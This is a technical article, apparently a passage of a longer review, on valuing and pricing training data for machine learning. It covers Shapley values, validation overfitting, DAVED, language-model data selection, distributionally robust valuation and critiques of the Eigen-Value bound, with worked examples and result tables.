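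The mix of cases in that study also differed from ordinary practice. Half of the validation cases had pneumonia, compared with 10% of the training images and about 1% of the full collection. The 100 most valuable images were all labeled as pneumonia. By the rule above, their values weight patients with and without pneumonia equally. At a hospital where 1% of patients have the disease, images that help mainly with those patients would add very little to plain accuracy.

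Even small errors in the validation cases can affect the values. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to validation inputs, as a data owner might to protect privacy. They used a nearest-neighbour model, which bases its answer on the most similar training records. The noise gave some cases different neighbours, so the credit went to different records. The values shrank towards zero and fewer were positive. Their correction brings the values close to the originals, but it uses statistics from the clean validation set, which a platform that receives only noisy cases won't have.

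### The data a buyer already owns

Two buyers with the same target can still value a dataset differently because they already own different data. If half of a buyer's patients are children and it has no data, it would value A's and B's data equally. If it already owns records of 90 children and 10 adults, its error is 0.056. Buying A's data would reduce this to 0.028, but buying B's would reduce it to 0.010. A buyer with these records would prefer B's data unless more than 90% of its patients were children.

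Amiri, Berdoz and Raskar (2022), in *Fundamentals of Task-Agnostic Data Valuation*, give the example of a buyer whose pictures of cats and dogs show only black animals. More pictures of black cats and dogs would be relevant but add little, and pictures of unrelated animals would be new but not very relevant. The buyer would gain most from pictures of cats and dogs in other colours.

A dataset's value to a buyer depends on how much data the buyer already owns, as well as on what that data contains. Adding a second hospital's X-rays lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of the settings Compton and colleagues tested, and in 51% when they cut the combined sets to the size of the original. Some of the benefit of outside data therefore comes from having more images, which a hospital with plenty of its own needs less.

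Records also lose usefulness at different rates as a dataset grows. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, found that a record's average contribution to a dataset of k records is close to c/k^α, where c and α depend on the record. In one test, they estimated the contributions of 1,000 film reviews to datasets of 100 to 1,000 reviews, and the formula explained about 99% of the variation. The exponent α was often between 1 and 1.5.

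The size of a buyer's dataset can change which of two records is worth more. A record's contribution is inversely proportional to the dataset's size raised to the power α, which varies between records. Suppose one record lowers the error by 0.010 in a dataset of 100 and has an α of 1.5, while another lowers it by 0.005 and has an α of 1. In a dataset of 1,000, the first lowers the error by about 0.0003 and the second by 0.0005. A small clinic would therefore pay more for the first record, and a large hospital would pay more for the second. Covert and colleagues tested fairly simple models, so the formula may not fit a large language model as well.

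Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, try to make a record's value less dependent on one buyer's holdings by averaging it over many random datasets from the same source. They prove that if the other training data comes from a different source but models are scored on the same test, the value changes by at most a constant times the distance between the sources. But for many standard training methods, this constant does not shrink as the dataset grows, while the values do. If the score runs from 0 to 1, the average value among 1,000 records is at most 0.001, so the guarantee is useful only for sources that are almost identical.

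### The buyer's model and its competitors

The type of model can also change how datasets rank, as it did for the UK Biobank centres. Shen, Raji and Chen found more agreement between models. When they trained models at one hospital and tested them at another, the changes in AUC had a correlation of 0.76 between logistic regression and a tree-based method, and 0.47 between the tree-based method and a neural network. A buyer with an unusual model has more reason to distrust values computed with someone else's model.

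Competition can change what a buyer will pay even when a dataset's measured contribution stays the same. Suppose two companies sell pneumonia software, and the dataset would improve either product by three points. A company gains $90,000 if it alone has the data and $40,000 if both have it, and it loses $30,000 if only its competitor has it. If the competitor is going to buy, the company will pay up to $70,000 to turn a loss of $30,000 into a gain of $40,000. It would pay up to $120,000 for an exclusive licence that would otherwise go to the competitor. The seller earns more by selling to both companies for $70,000 each, which leaves each company $30,000 worse off than if neither had bought.

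### What "objective" can still mean

A dataset's contribution is objective in that anyone can check the calculation, but it also depends on the target cases, the buyer's existing data, the training method, the score and the formula. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, accept that dependence on the test set is "intrinsic to the task and unavoidable". They are more concerned about choices that change the payments but are not required by the task.

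The Shapley value requires a score for models trained on very small collections of records, but some methods can't train a model on so few. An ordinary linear regression with 100 inputs, for example, has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records. An evaluator could switch to a different method for small collections or count them as worthless, but either way would have to choose a size cut-off. Diehl and Wilson tried different cut-offs of up to a tenth of the data. On a credit dataset, the median record's payment differed between its best and worst cut-offs by about five times the average payment per record, although the model trained on all the data was the same.

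A dishonest platform could calculate the payments under several reasonable rules and then announce the one that favours its preferred sellers. Diehl and Wilson show that this often takes little extra computation, because the platform can reuse its existing scores. Publishing the rule afterwards would not reveal the manipulation. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree on the target cases and the other choices before anyone calculates a value.

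Some comparisons hold for every buyer. If a third seller, C, has records of 90 children and 90 adults, its data is at least as good as A's for any mix of patients, whatever records the buyer already has. But buyers would still disagree about how much more to pay for it. Suppose two buyers have no data, and children make up 95% of the first buyer's patients and 5% of the second's. Choosing C over A lowers the error by 0.004 for the first buyer and by 0.084 for the second. If both value accuracy equally, C's extra 80 adult records are worth 19 times as much to the second buyer.

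## Can a buyer choose data by testing it on a small sample of their own cases?

A dataset's value depends on the buyer's patients, so a hospital could ask for a score on its own patients. Ideally, it would have labelled X-rays from a fair sample of the people it will treat, which would give an unbiased estimate of any one model's accuracy. But if the hospital tests many datasets on the same X-rays and buys the one with the highest score, that score will be too high, because it is partly due to chance.

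*DAVED* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the extreme in which a buyer has only one validation case. The buyer would choose records that resemble that case, and the model would be of little use for anyone else. If the case is an X-ray showing pneumonia, even a dataset that labels every image "pneumonia" gets a perfect score. Researchers call this overfitting to the validation set.

Testing on more cases makes the best score less inflated, but doesn't remove the inflation entirely. Suppose twenty sellers offer datasets, and a model trained on any of them would be right for 85% of the hospital's patients. On 100 labelled cases, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.6 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 92% on average. A hospital that pays $30,000 a point would then overpay by about $200,000. With 1,000 cases, the best score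 would be only about 2 points too high. Both errors would be smaller in practice, because models trained on different datasets tend to get the same cases wrong.

The hospital can correct the price by testing the chosen dataset again on fresh cases, but it still won't know whether another dataset would have been better. The risk of choosing badly also grows with the number of options. With three clinics, the hospital has seven possible purchases, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 records from 1,000, and some of them will fit almost any small validation set by chance.

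### A lower bound on the damage

Lu and colleagues prove how bad this can get for a linear model, which predicts an answer by multiplying each of d features of a case by a weight and adding the results. They compare the data that scores best on the validation set with the best selection the buyer could have made. In the worst case, the expected difference in squared error on new cases is at least

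c × σ² × d / n

where n is the number of validation cases, σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers, and c is a fixed constant.

The proof assumes that the validation and future cases come from the same distribution, that the true relation is linear with independent noise, that the features are bounded, and that the sellers' pool is large. The result is for the worst case over both the true relation and the records in the pool.

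Suppose a hospital predicts patients' length of stay from 48 features, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 days, so σ² is 25. With 100 validation cases and c set to 1 for illustration, the excess error is 12 squared days, which raises the typical error from 5 days to about 6.1. With 1,000 validation cases, the typical error would be about 5.1 days.

An ordinary regression on the validation cases alone also has an excess error of order σ²d/n. So in the worst case, the hospital could have trained on its own 100 patients, without the purchased data, and done about as well. This is because a sufficiently varied pool contains selections that produce almost any linear model, so searching for the selection with the lowest validation error is an indirect way of fitting the model to the validation cases.

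Purchased data can still be useful despite the bound. If the sellers' patients follow the same relation as the hospital's, a regression on 35,000 of them chosen at random would have an excess error of only about 0.03 squared days. The bound matters most to a buyer who picks a few records from a huge pool. It matters much less to a hospital choosing among three whole datasets, because it has too few options to imitate whatever model it likes.

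A buyer with many labelled cases can test data reliably but has less need to buy it. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) describes three regimes, which depend on the number of patients available from the target hospital. With very few, it is best to train only on outside data and not use the target patients even to choose between models. With more, it is best to refit the outside model on the target patients, and with many, it is best to train on the target patients alone.

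### Why the highest Shapley values can make a poor purchase

Choosing the datasets with the highest Shapley values can fail even without overfitting. The three clinics all have a Shapley value of 4.67 points, yet A and C are a better pair to buy than A and B. The values would also be the same if each clinic always added 4.67 points whatever the hospital already had, but then the choice of pair wouldn't matter.

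*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this ambiguity is general. For any list of Shapley values and any two different selections, neither of them empty or complete, there is a utility function with exactly those values that makes the first selection better, and another that makes the second better. A rule that uses only the values therefore can't do better in the worst case than a coin toss. With 20 datasets there are more than a million possible selections, each with its own score, and the Shapley formula reduces those scores to 20 numbers. The same result holds for leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

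This theorem allows any utility function at all, while real training produces more orderly ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues identify two situations in which picking the highest Shapley values is optimal. One is a pool of good and bad records, where swapping a bad record for a good one never lowers the score and the buyer wants exactly as many records as there are good ones. The other is a utility function of the form

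U(S) = f(w₀ + sum of the weights wᵢ of the datasets in S)

where f never decreases. Each dataset has a fixed weight, and the score depends only on the total. Returns can diminish, but one dataset can't be better than another in some company and worse in other company.

The clinics break this rule. A alone beats C alone, by 10 points to 6, so A would need a larger weight than C. But A and C together beat A and B together, so C would need a larger weight than B, and therefore than A, since A and B are equivalent.

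Wang, Yang and colleagues trained logistic regressions on several datasets and compared the records with the highest Shapley values to 50,000 random selections of the same size. On clean data, the Shapley selection performed about as well as the average random selection and far worse than the best. When they flipped many of the labels, it matched or beat the best random selection. This fits the earlier findings that Shapley values work well for finding wrong labels.

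They scored each selection on the same validation set they had used to compute the values, so overfitting to that set can't explain the poor results on clean data, and results on new cases might be worse. As a check that needs no extra training, they suggest fitting a function of the form above to the scores already collected. The better the fit, the better Shapley selection tended to work. When the fit was poor, its performance was hard to predict.

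#### Keeping the values for each case

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, try to rescue Shapley values by keeping a separate one for each validation case. Averaging them hides what each record is good at. Their method, NASH, adds up the chosen records' values for each case, calls the total s, and picks records one at a time to maximise

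sum over the validation cases of −exp(−λs)

where λ is a setting. A case that already has a high total gains little from more of the same help.

Suppose two sellers have identical images, and either set is enough to get two of three validation cases right. Only a third seller's images get the last case right. The first two sellers each have a value of 0.5 for each of the first two cases, and the third has a value of 1 for the last, so all three totals are 1. If λ is 1 and the buyer already has one of the identical datasets, adding the other would raise the objective by 0.48 and adding the third seller's would raise it by 0.63, so NASH selects the third seller's.

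In tests with small tabular datasets and with the language models BERT and Llama-2-7B, NASH beat random selection and ordinary Shapley selection at every size tried. It adds little computation, because the platform already needs the separate values to calculate the average. But Tian, Fan and colleagues report accuracy on validation cases, so the results show better coverage of those cases, not how much of the gain would carry over to new ones.

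### Sharing credit and deciding what to buy

These failures come from using the same number to divide a gain among sellers and to choose what to buy. A platform divides the gain after training, when it has already used the sellers' data. Before a purchase, the buyer needs to know how much the next dataset would add to what it already has, and whether the addition would help with future patients.

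Lu and colleagues accept Shapley values for assigning credit afterwards and object only to using them to choose data. Their own market separates choosing data from assigning credit. The platform decides which records to buy, and sellers receive the listed price for each record regardless of how much it turns out to help. A real buyer also has to decide before receiving the data, usually from a small preview.

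### Choosing with unlabelled cases

DAVED, short for Data Acquisition via Experimental Design, needs the buyer's cases but not their labels. It comes from a branch of statistics that decides which measurements to take before anyone takes them. For a linear model, how uncertain a prediction will be depends on the features of the training records and not on their labels. If x is the list of features of a case, the variance of its prediction is

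σ² × xᵀ (Σ wⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ)⁻¹ x

where wⱼ is 1 for the records bought and 0 for the rest. The matrix in brackets measures how much information the purchased records carry about each combination of features. DAVED looks for the records that make the average variance over the buyer's cases as small as possible within the budget.

The heart-rate example is a simple case. If the training data has n₁ children and n₂ adults, and a share q of the buyer's patients are children, the formula gives q/n₁ + (1 − q)/n₂, the same error as before. The buyer can calculate it by counting patients, without measuring their heart rates.

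Statisticians call this criterion V-optimality. *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) notes that finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact answer for a large pool. Lu and colleagues approximate it with a greedy procedure:

1. Give every record on offer the same weight.
2. For each record, calculate how fast the average variance would fall if its weight rose, and divide by its price.
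3. Raise the weight of the record with the best result and shrink all the others.
4. Update the matrix and repeat, two to five times as often as the number of records to be bought.
5. Draw records at random in proportion to their weights until the money runs out.

In the heart-rate example, step 2 gives q/n₁² for a child's record and (1 − q)/n₂² for an adult's, before dividing by price. Suppose a hospital has data on 90 children and 10 adults, and 95% of its patients are children. It should still prefer an adult's record unless it costs more than about four times as much as a child's. If the hospital chose the records most like its typical patient, it would buy children's records instead.

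Lu and colleagues prove that, for a theoretical version of the procedure, the gap between its result and the best possible one shrinks roughly in proportion to (log t)/t, where t is the number of purchases. Sellers can do the calculation in step 2 on their own computers, but they need the features of the buyer's cases, which they could also use to tailor what they offer.

### The medical experiments

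Lu and colleagues tested DAVED on medical data with 100 simulated buyers, each of whom wanted a prediction for one case. A pretrained model turned images and text into lists of numbers, and a linear regression trained on the purchased records made the prediction. KNN Shapley and other methods that need labelled validation cases got 100 of them. Data-OOB instead judges each record by how well models trained without it predict its label. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over budgets of up to 100 records for images and text and up to 10 for length of stay.

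| Prediction | Records on offer | Random | KNN Shapley | Data-OOB | DAVED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from X-rays (months) | 12,000 | 1,309 | 1,387 | 1,020 | 785 |
| Skin tone from photographs | 15,000 | 1.49 | 1.82 | 1.35 | 0.67 |
| Rating from drug reviews | 3,500 | 21.4 | 19.0 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Length of stay (days) | 35,000 | 284 | 230 | 216 | 171 |
| Length of stay (days) | 1,000 | 301 | 176 | 170 | 207 |

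On the bone age task, DAVED cut the typical error from about 36 months to 28, which is still more than two years. All four methods that used labelled cases did worse than random selection on that task, although all four beat it on the drug reviews. When only 1,000 hospital records were available, four other methods did better than DAVED. A faster version of DAVED that scores every record once was much less reliable, with an error of 660 on the larger set of hospital records.

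Overfitting aside, part of DAVED's advantage came from how the comparison was set up. DAVED chose records for the one case each buyer wanted to predict, while its rivals were given a general sample of labelled cases. Lu and colleagues found that errors rose when they optimised for more cases at once, and they recommend one to eight per purchase. The method therefore suits a patient who wants a second opinion on one X-ray better than a hospital buying data for thousands of future patients.

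#### What unlabelled cases cannot reveal

DAVED also assumes that the relation between input and answer is the same for the buyer and every seller. Lu and colleagues say the problem is intractable when that relation differs, which is called concept shift. For example, a clinic could have images that look ideal for the hospital's patients but are labeled using an older definition of pneumonia. Buyers and sellers in the experiments came from the same datasets, so the results don't show what happens when this assumption fails.

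The variance formula doesn't use the sellers' labels either, so a clinic that labelled its X-rays at random would look as useful as one that had three radiologists label them. The hospital could detect random labels with a small labelled sample, because a model trained on those labels would do badly on it, though the sample may be too small to rank a thousand good records. The hospital could therefore use its labelled cases to reject bad sellers and its unlabelled ones to decide which of the remaining records it lacks.

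### Tests on language models

Developers who adapt language models usually avoid the worst case. In *Train on Validation (ToV)*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) had 1,024 labelled examples of a target task and a pool of 36,864 training examples. They trained a model briefly on the target examples and measured how much its predictions changed on each example in the pool. If training on the target task changes the prediction on a pool example a lot, training on that example should also help with the target task, because to a first approximation the effect is the same in both directions.

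They chose half of the training data by this score and half at random, to keep it varied. On 10,000 new target cases, this gave Llama-3-8B a lower loss than random selection in all five instruction-following experiments. The improvement was sometimes as large as that from doubling the amount of training data. It was small when the whole pool already came from the target source, as expected. So about a thousand labelled cases can guide a purchase without severe overfitting. Their three baselines did not include a model trained only on the 1,024 target examples, a comparison suggested by the bound of Lu and colleagues.

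Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) had more mixed results in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They used small sets of examples from five tasks, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge, to select 500 to 10,000 training examples for Llama-2-7B. Targeted selection usually beat random selection when the number of training examples was small. As the number grew, random selection often matched or beat popular methods, and in some settings even the best selection left the model no better than it was before this training.

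A lower loss on the buyer's sample also didn't guarantee better scores on the task. Nayak and colleagues ranked the pool by similarity to the sample and trained on 500 examples from the closest tenth. Using gradients to measure similarity gave a much lower loss on the sample than using a standard text-comparison model, but the examples selected with the text-comparison model led to better scores on four of the five tasks. A buyer who paid for the reduction in loss would have paid more for the less useful data. Jain and colleagues also measured their gains as reductions in loss, so these may not translate fully into better answers.

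Like DAVED, the method in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) uses the actual question to choose training data. It fine-tunes a language model separately for each prompt, on examples chosen to reduce the model's uncertainty about the response. On the Pile, it consistently did better than picking the examples most similar to the prompt, which tends to select near-duplicates.

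A buyer choosing data for later use has only a sample of cases to represent the ones the model will be used on. Nayak and colleagues prove an upper limit on the model's loss in use that includes two distances, one between the chosen data and the buyer's sample, and one between the sample and the later cases. Choosing better data can reduce only the first distance. If a hospital's sample comes from this year's patients and next year's patients differ, the second distance stays the same whatever data the hospital buys.

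## Can data be priced before anyone knows where the model will be used?

A seller who lists a dataset on a public marketplace usually has to set a price before any buyer appears, so it can't test the data on a buyer's cases. *Distributionally Robust Data Valuation* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives AWS Data Exchange as an example. The same problem arises when several hospitals pool their records to train a shared model and another hospital with different patients joins later. Most valuation methods don't work here. *KAIROS* (2025), for instance, scores a record by how it changes the distance between the training data and a clean validation set from the target distribution, and the marketplace seller has no such set.

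Lin and colleagues instead start from the seller's mix of cases, consider every other mix within a certain distance of it, and find the one on which the model's error is largest. A dataset's worst-case value is how much it lowers that largest error.

### The worst mix within reach

Let p(x) be the share of case x in the seller's distribution P, and q(x) its share in a possible buyer's distribution Q. Lin and colleagues measure the distance between the two with the chi-squared divergence:

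χ²(Q, P) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x) − 1]²

The set of possible buyers contains every Q for which this is at most ε. The worst-case error R is the highest average error a model has on any mix in the set. The worst-case value of record i is then

R(model trained without i) − R(model trained with i)

This is a leave-one-out value with a different score, and the same score could go into the Shapley or Banzhaf formula.

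Seller A from the heart-rate example has records of 90 children and 10 adults. If children make up a share q of a buyer's patients, the distance between the buyer's mix and A's is (q − 0.9)²/0.09. With ε set to 1, the set covers buyers with 60% to 100% children. A's data gives an error of 0.020 for a buyer with A's own mix and 0.047 for a buyer with 60% children, the highest error in the set. With ε set to 9, the set also includes a clinic that sees only adults, and the worst-case error is 0.1.

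For any model, the worst-case error is at most

average error + √ε × standard deviation of the error across cases

and it equals this when ε is small enough. A dataset can therefore have a high worst-case value because it evens out the model's errors, even if it does little for the average. Suppose A adds ten more adults. For a buyer with A's own mix, the error falls by 0.005, five times as much as it would with ten more children. With ε at 1, the worst-case error falls by 0.020, thirty times as much as with the children.

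If a buyer serves only a group that makes up a share s of the seller's cases, the buyer's distance is 1/s − 1. The distance is 1 if the group makes up half of the cases and 99 if it makes up a hundredth.

### How far one record moves the model

To calculate a worst-case error, the seller would need a huge sample that includes the patients of every possible buyer, as well as a value for ε. Lin and colleagues concede that such a sample is usually unavailable and that it is unclear how to find the right ε. They therefore use a stand-in called model deviation, which is the distance between the model trained with a record and the model trained without it:

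deviation(i) = ‖f₋ᵢ − f‖

The definition is for kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new case from its similarity to each training record. For a neural network, two records count as similar if training on either would push the untrained network's parameters in the same direction. The calculation needs only the untrained network's gradients, so no training is required.

Their main theorem says that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

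worst-case value of i ≤ κ × deviation(i) + 2M₁M₂ √(ln(2/δ)/2n)

where n is the number of records, M₁ is the largest ratio of q(x) to p(x), M₂ is the largest possible loss, and κ is the same for every record and grows with ε. The last term can be far larger than any record's real effect. With 3,000 records, a loss of at most 1, a ratio of up to 11 and a δ of 5%, it is about 0.55.

A shorter argument removes that term. If two models are a distance D apart, their predictions for any case differ by at most a fixed multiple of D, and so do their losses. The same bound therefore holds for any mix of cases, so the highest error among buyers can't change by more than that multiple of D.

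The shorter argument also shows how little model deviation measures. Model deviation sets the same limit on how much a record can help a buyer and how much it can harm one. It is never negative, even when a record's worst-case value is. It also doesn't depend on ε, so a seller gets the same values whether it expects buyers to be much like itself or very different.

#### Surprising records and wrong ones

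For kernel regression, the deviation can be split into two factors:

deviation(i) = |yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)| × hᵢ

The first factor is how badly the model trained without the record predicts that record's label, and hᵢ depends only on the inputs. A wrong label usually makes the first factor larger. Errors affect a plain average in a similar way. If ten adults have an average heart rate of 70, adding a record of 75 moves the average by about 0.5, while adding a record of 170, mistyped for 70, moves it by about 9 and makes the estimate worse for every buyer.

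Lin and colleagues partly anticipate this. They prove that a record's deviation must be low when many other records have the same label and closely resemble it, and they call a record unique when few others do. Among photographs of birds and aeroplanes, the images with the highest deviation looked unlike the rest of their class. They note that anomalous records may also avoid low values for this reason, and they leave distinguishing anomalous records from unique ones to future work.

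### What the selection tests found

Lin and colleagues tested their method on three tabular datasets and two image datasets. They scored between 1,000 and 4,000 records with each method, trained a model on the highest-scoring ones, and measured its worst-case error. For that measurement, they treated a separate set of at least 10,000 records as the seller's whole distribution and used a program to find the reweighting that raised the model's error most. The rival methods had no validation cases, so they used the training data instead. The table compares the worst-case error of random selection and model deviation, averaged over five runs, and lower is better.

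| Model | Prediction | Random, 45% kept | Deviation, 45% kept | Random, 20% kept | Deviation, 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | House prices | 4.25 | 3.42 | 4.95 | 3.84 |
| Neural network | Shared-ride prices | 272 | 266 | 395 | 289 |
| Neural network | Diabetes readmissions | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Kernel regression | House prices | 2.53 | 2.56 | 2.87 | 4.89 |
| Kernel regression | Shared-ride prices | 393 | 362 | 408 | 557 |
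| Kernel regression | Diabetes readmissions | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.48 |

Neural networks did better with model deviation in every row, although leave-one-out values came close on ride prices. With kernel regression, keeping the top 20% of records by model deviation gave a much higher worst-case error than random selection on all three tables (71% higher for house prices), possibly because the most surprising records include many odd or mistaken ones, which have more influence when there is little other data. Model deviation did help kernel regression on both image collections.

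Other results support the stand-in more directly. On house prices, records with larger deviations tended to have larger worst-case values, and the relation became steeper as ε rose from 0.1 to 10. When the researchers removed the most valuable images of handwritten digits first, model deviation had no clear advantage over the other methods at ε close to 0 but was clearly ahead at ε = 100. So the method is most useful when buyers differ widely, the situation it was designed for.

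### Buyers the set leaves out

The chi-squared set includes only buyers whose cases all occur somewhere in the seller's distribution. If a buyer has adult patients and the seller's distribution has none, p(x) is zero for those patients and no value of ε is large enough to include the buyer. Lin and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that a buyer whose data is more extensive than the seller's may not want to buy. But Q describes the patients a hospital will treat, who may differ from those in its records. A general hospital with few X-rays of children has a good reason to buy from a children's hospital, even if the seller has never treated an adult.

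The set is defined around the distribution that the seller's records came from, so it still accounts for a rare kind of patient who is missing from the records by chance. But the seller sees only its records, so it can't easily tell a kind of patient it missed by chance from one it would never meet. The set also allows only for covariate shift, not concept shift.

Lin and colleagues reply that a careful choice of P and ε can bring more buyers into the set, and that their method works even when some remain outside. They tested this by dividing the large collection into 50 clusters of similar records and treating each cluster as a buyer. When they removed the most valuable records first, the loss of the worst-served cluster rose fastest if model deviation had ranked the records. However, every cluster came from the seller's own distribution. A cluster with 2% of the records is at a distance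 of 49 from that distribution, so the test covers very unusual mixes of the seller's cases, but no kinds of case that the seller lacks.

### A bound from the spread of the data

In October 2025, Youngjun Choi and colleagues at Yonsei University proposed *Eigen-Value*, a much faster method that also needs no cases from the buyer. A pretrained network first turns each record into a list of d numbers, or features. The covariance matrix of these features shows how they vary together. Its largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the variance in the direction in which the records differ most, and its smallest, λmin, is the variance in the direction in which they differ least. The method rests on this bound:

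loss on OOD cases ≤ loss on familiar cases + [√d × λmax + √(d² − d)] / λmin

The derivation has four steps:

1. The loss on OOD cases is at most the loss on familiar cases plus the largest gap between the two losses that any model could have.
2. Both losses are normalised to lie between 0 and 1. The proof replaces the gap with the ratio of the two losses, which is never smaller than the gap.
3. Near a model that fits both kinds of cases almost perfectly, each loss is shaped like a bowl. The ratio is then at most the steepest curvature of the OOD bowl divided by the flattest curvature of the familiar one.
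4. In logistic regression, the curvature is related to the covariance of the features, so the proof substitutes one for the other. It estimates the unknown OOD covariance from the seller's.

The fourth step assumes that every feature has the same variance in both places and that only the correlations between features change. Choi and colleagues argue that normalising the features makes this plausible. They also plot the features of 1,000 records from each of two sources and show that they partly overlap, but features that overlap can still have different variances. For example, a scanner with stronger contrast could easily increase the variance of some features. Standardising the features separately for each source would make the variances match, but the seller would need the buyer's cases to do that.

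#### What the eigenvalue term rewards

To value a record, the method estimates how much the added term would change without it. Recalculating the eigenvalues for every record would be slow, so it uses a standard approximation. If x is the record's list of features and u is the direction that belongs to an eigenvalue, removing the record lowers that eigenvalue by about (u·x)²/n. The term then changes by about

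A × (u_min·x)² / (n λmin²) − √d × (u_max·x)² / (n λmin)

where A is the numerator in the bound.

Suppose 100 records have two features, age and blood pressure, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.6. The eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. Removing a patient who is one standard deviation above average on both features lowers the term by 0.07. Removing a patient who is one standard deviation above average in age but one below in blood pressure raises it by 0.46. The second patient gets the higher value because few other patients are older with low blood pressure.

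The term does not depend on labels, so an X-ray scores the same whether or not its label is correct. Choi and colleagues therefore add it to the values from a method that uses labels.

### A limit of 795 on a loss of at most 1

Suppose the features have a variance of 1 and there are 768 of them, the number produced by RoBERTa-base, the network that the tests use for text. The eigenvalues average 1, so λmax is at least 1 and λmin is at most 1. The added term is therefore at least

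√768 + √(768² − 768) ≈ 795

The bound is thus 795, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. Real data makes the term even larger. With 1,000 records and 768 unrelated features, λmin would typically be about 0.015, which raises the term to about 57,000.

Better data can't make the bound informative, because the second step of the derivation replaces the gap between two losses with the ratio of the larger to the smaller. The losses lie between 0 and 1, so the gap is never more than 1, while the ratio is never less than 1. The fourth step also contains an error. It replaces the curvature with a multiple of the covariance in both the numerator and the denominator of a fraction. The curvature is at most that multiple, so the replacement is valid in the numerator, but in the denominator it can make the fraction too small. The proof therefore doesn't establish even the very loose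 limit.

The formula has another problem when there are fewer records than features. A covariance matrix built from n records has at most n eigenvalues above zero. The tests on the CIFAR-10 photographs used 1,000 records and 2,048 features from the network ResNet-50, so at least 1,048 of the eigenvalues are zero, and the formula divides by zero. A computer may return a tiny number instead of an exact zero, and rounding errors would then affect the values. Using only the positive eigenvalues or adding a small constant to all of them would avoid this, but the published formula does neither, and the results would depend on which fix was used.

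Before adding the term to the other method's values, Choi and colleagues subtract the average of those values from it, divide by the standard deviation of those values, and multiply by a weight of at most 1. The sum no longer estimates a loss, so a seller can use it to rank records but not to promise a buyer any level of accuracy.

### Training on the least valuable half

A bound can be uninformative and still produce a useful ranking, and Choi and colleagues tested the ranking directly. They valued 1,000 records, discarded the more valuable half, trained a logistic regression on the rest, and tested it on cases from a different source. A good method should leave only poor records, so lower accuracy indicates a better method. The table gives accuracy in percent for model deviation, for KNN Shapley (Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour model) and for Data-OOB, the last two with and without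 the eigenvalue term.

| Test cases | Random | Model deviation | KNN Shapley | KNN Shapley + term | Data-OOB | Data-OOB + term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, distorted photographs | 47.01 | 46.57 | 38.84 | 38.68 | 44.67 | 43.65 |
| SUN09, photographs from another source | 69.56 | 68.12 | 55.85 | 49.08 | 62.94 | 62.79 |
| Amazon reviews of books | 82.87 | 85.32 | 65.55 | 55.85 | 73.97 | 56.15 |
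| Amazon reviews of electronics | 70.47 | 76.87 | 60.92 | 47.92 | 64.52 | 48.12 |

The term helped a great deal with the reviews, but on the distorted photographs it lowered the accuracy of KNN Shapley by only 0.16 points, which could easily be due to the choice of records. The results were also uneven at a larger scale. When the researchers valued 30,000 ImageNet photographs and tested the models on a newer version of the collection, the term lowered accuracy from 59.22% to 54.76% with Data-OOB, but only from 40.39% to 40.34% with KNN Shapley.

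Model deviation did worse than random selection on both sets of reviews. The records it ranked lowest made a better training set than a random half, by more than six points for electronics. A possible explanation is that many of the records with high deviations were misleading rather than informative.

Low accuracy in this test can have more than one cause. Choi and colleagues set the neighbourhood size for KNN Shapley to 1,000. With 1,000 training records, every record is a neighbour of every validation case, so under the standard formula a record's value depends only on how common its label is among those cases. The lowest-valued half would contain mainly the rarer labels, and a model trained on it would perform badly wherever it was used. The eigenvalue term would then rank records that share a label, so its effect with this method may be a poor guide to its effect with a well-tuned one.

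A second test, which is closer to what a buyer does, started with 1,000 records and added the most valuable ones from another 1,000. Across photographs and reviews, the models were more accurate on the new source when the values included the term. This test matters more to a purchase than the removal test, because a method can be good at finding bad records but not the best ones.

#### Speed and stability

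For 2,000 records, the eigenvalue term took less than a second to calculate, while model deviation took nearly 30 minutes. The program for model deviation inverts a large matrix once for every record. For kernel regression, much of that work is avoidable because standard leave-one-out algebra allows every record's deviation to be calculated using a single inverted matrix. The timings therefore compare two programs, and the underlying methods may be closer in speed.

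Choi and colleagues tested stability by valuing 300 photographs five times, keeping 290 of them and replacing the other ten each time. A seller would want the values of the 290 to stay about the same.

| Method | Standard deviation of a record's rank | Rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 48.6 | 0.05 |
| Model deviation | 34.3 | 0.45 |
| Data-OOB + term | 19.2 | 0.77 |
| KNN Shapley + term | 7.8 | 0.97 |

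Model deviation's correlation of 0.45 is well above the 0.05 for random values, although Choi and colleagues describe it as close to random here. The correlation is still too low for setting prices, because a seller's income would depend heavily on which ten other records were on offer. The table has no results for Data-OOB or KNN Shapley alone, so some of the stability may come from those methods rather than the eigenvalue term.

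### How wide can a guarantee be?

A seller who wants to promise a level of performance needs an upper limit on the model's error that is both correct and low enough to be useful. Tanaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive one for models that answer yes-or-no questions in *Distributionally Robust Coreset Selection under Covariate Shift*. They aim to shrink a training set without losing too much accuracy when the mix of cases changes.

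They first train a model on all the data. They then calculate how far its parameters could move if a developer kept only some of the records and reweighted them for a new mix. A validation case counts as safe if every model within that distance gets it right. If s is the share of safe cases, and the buyer's mix is within a chi-squared distance ε of the validation mix, their limit can be written as

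error ≤ 1 − s + √(ε × s × (1 − s))

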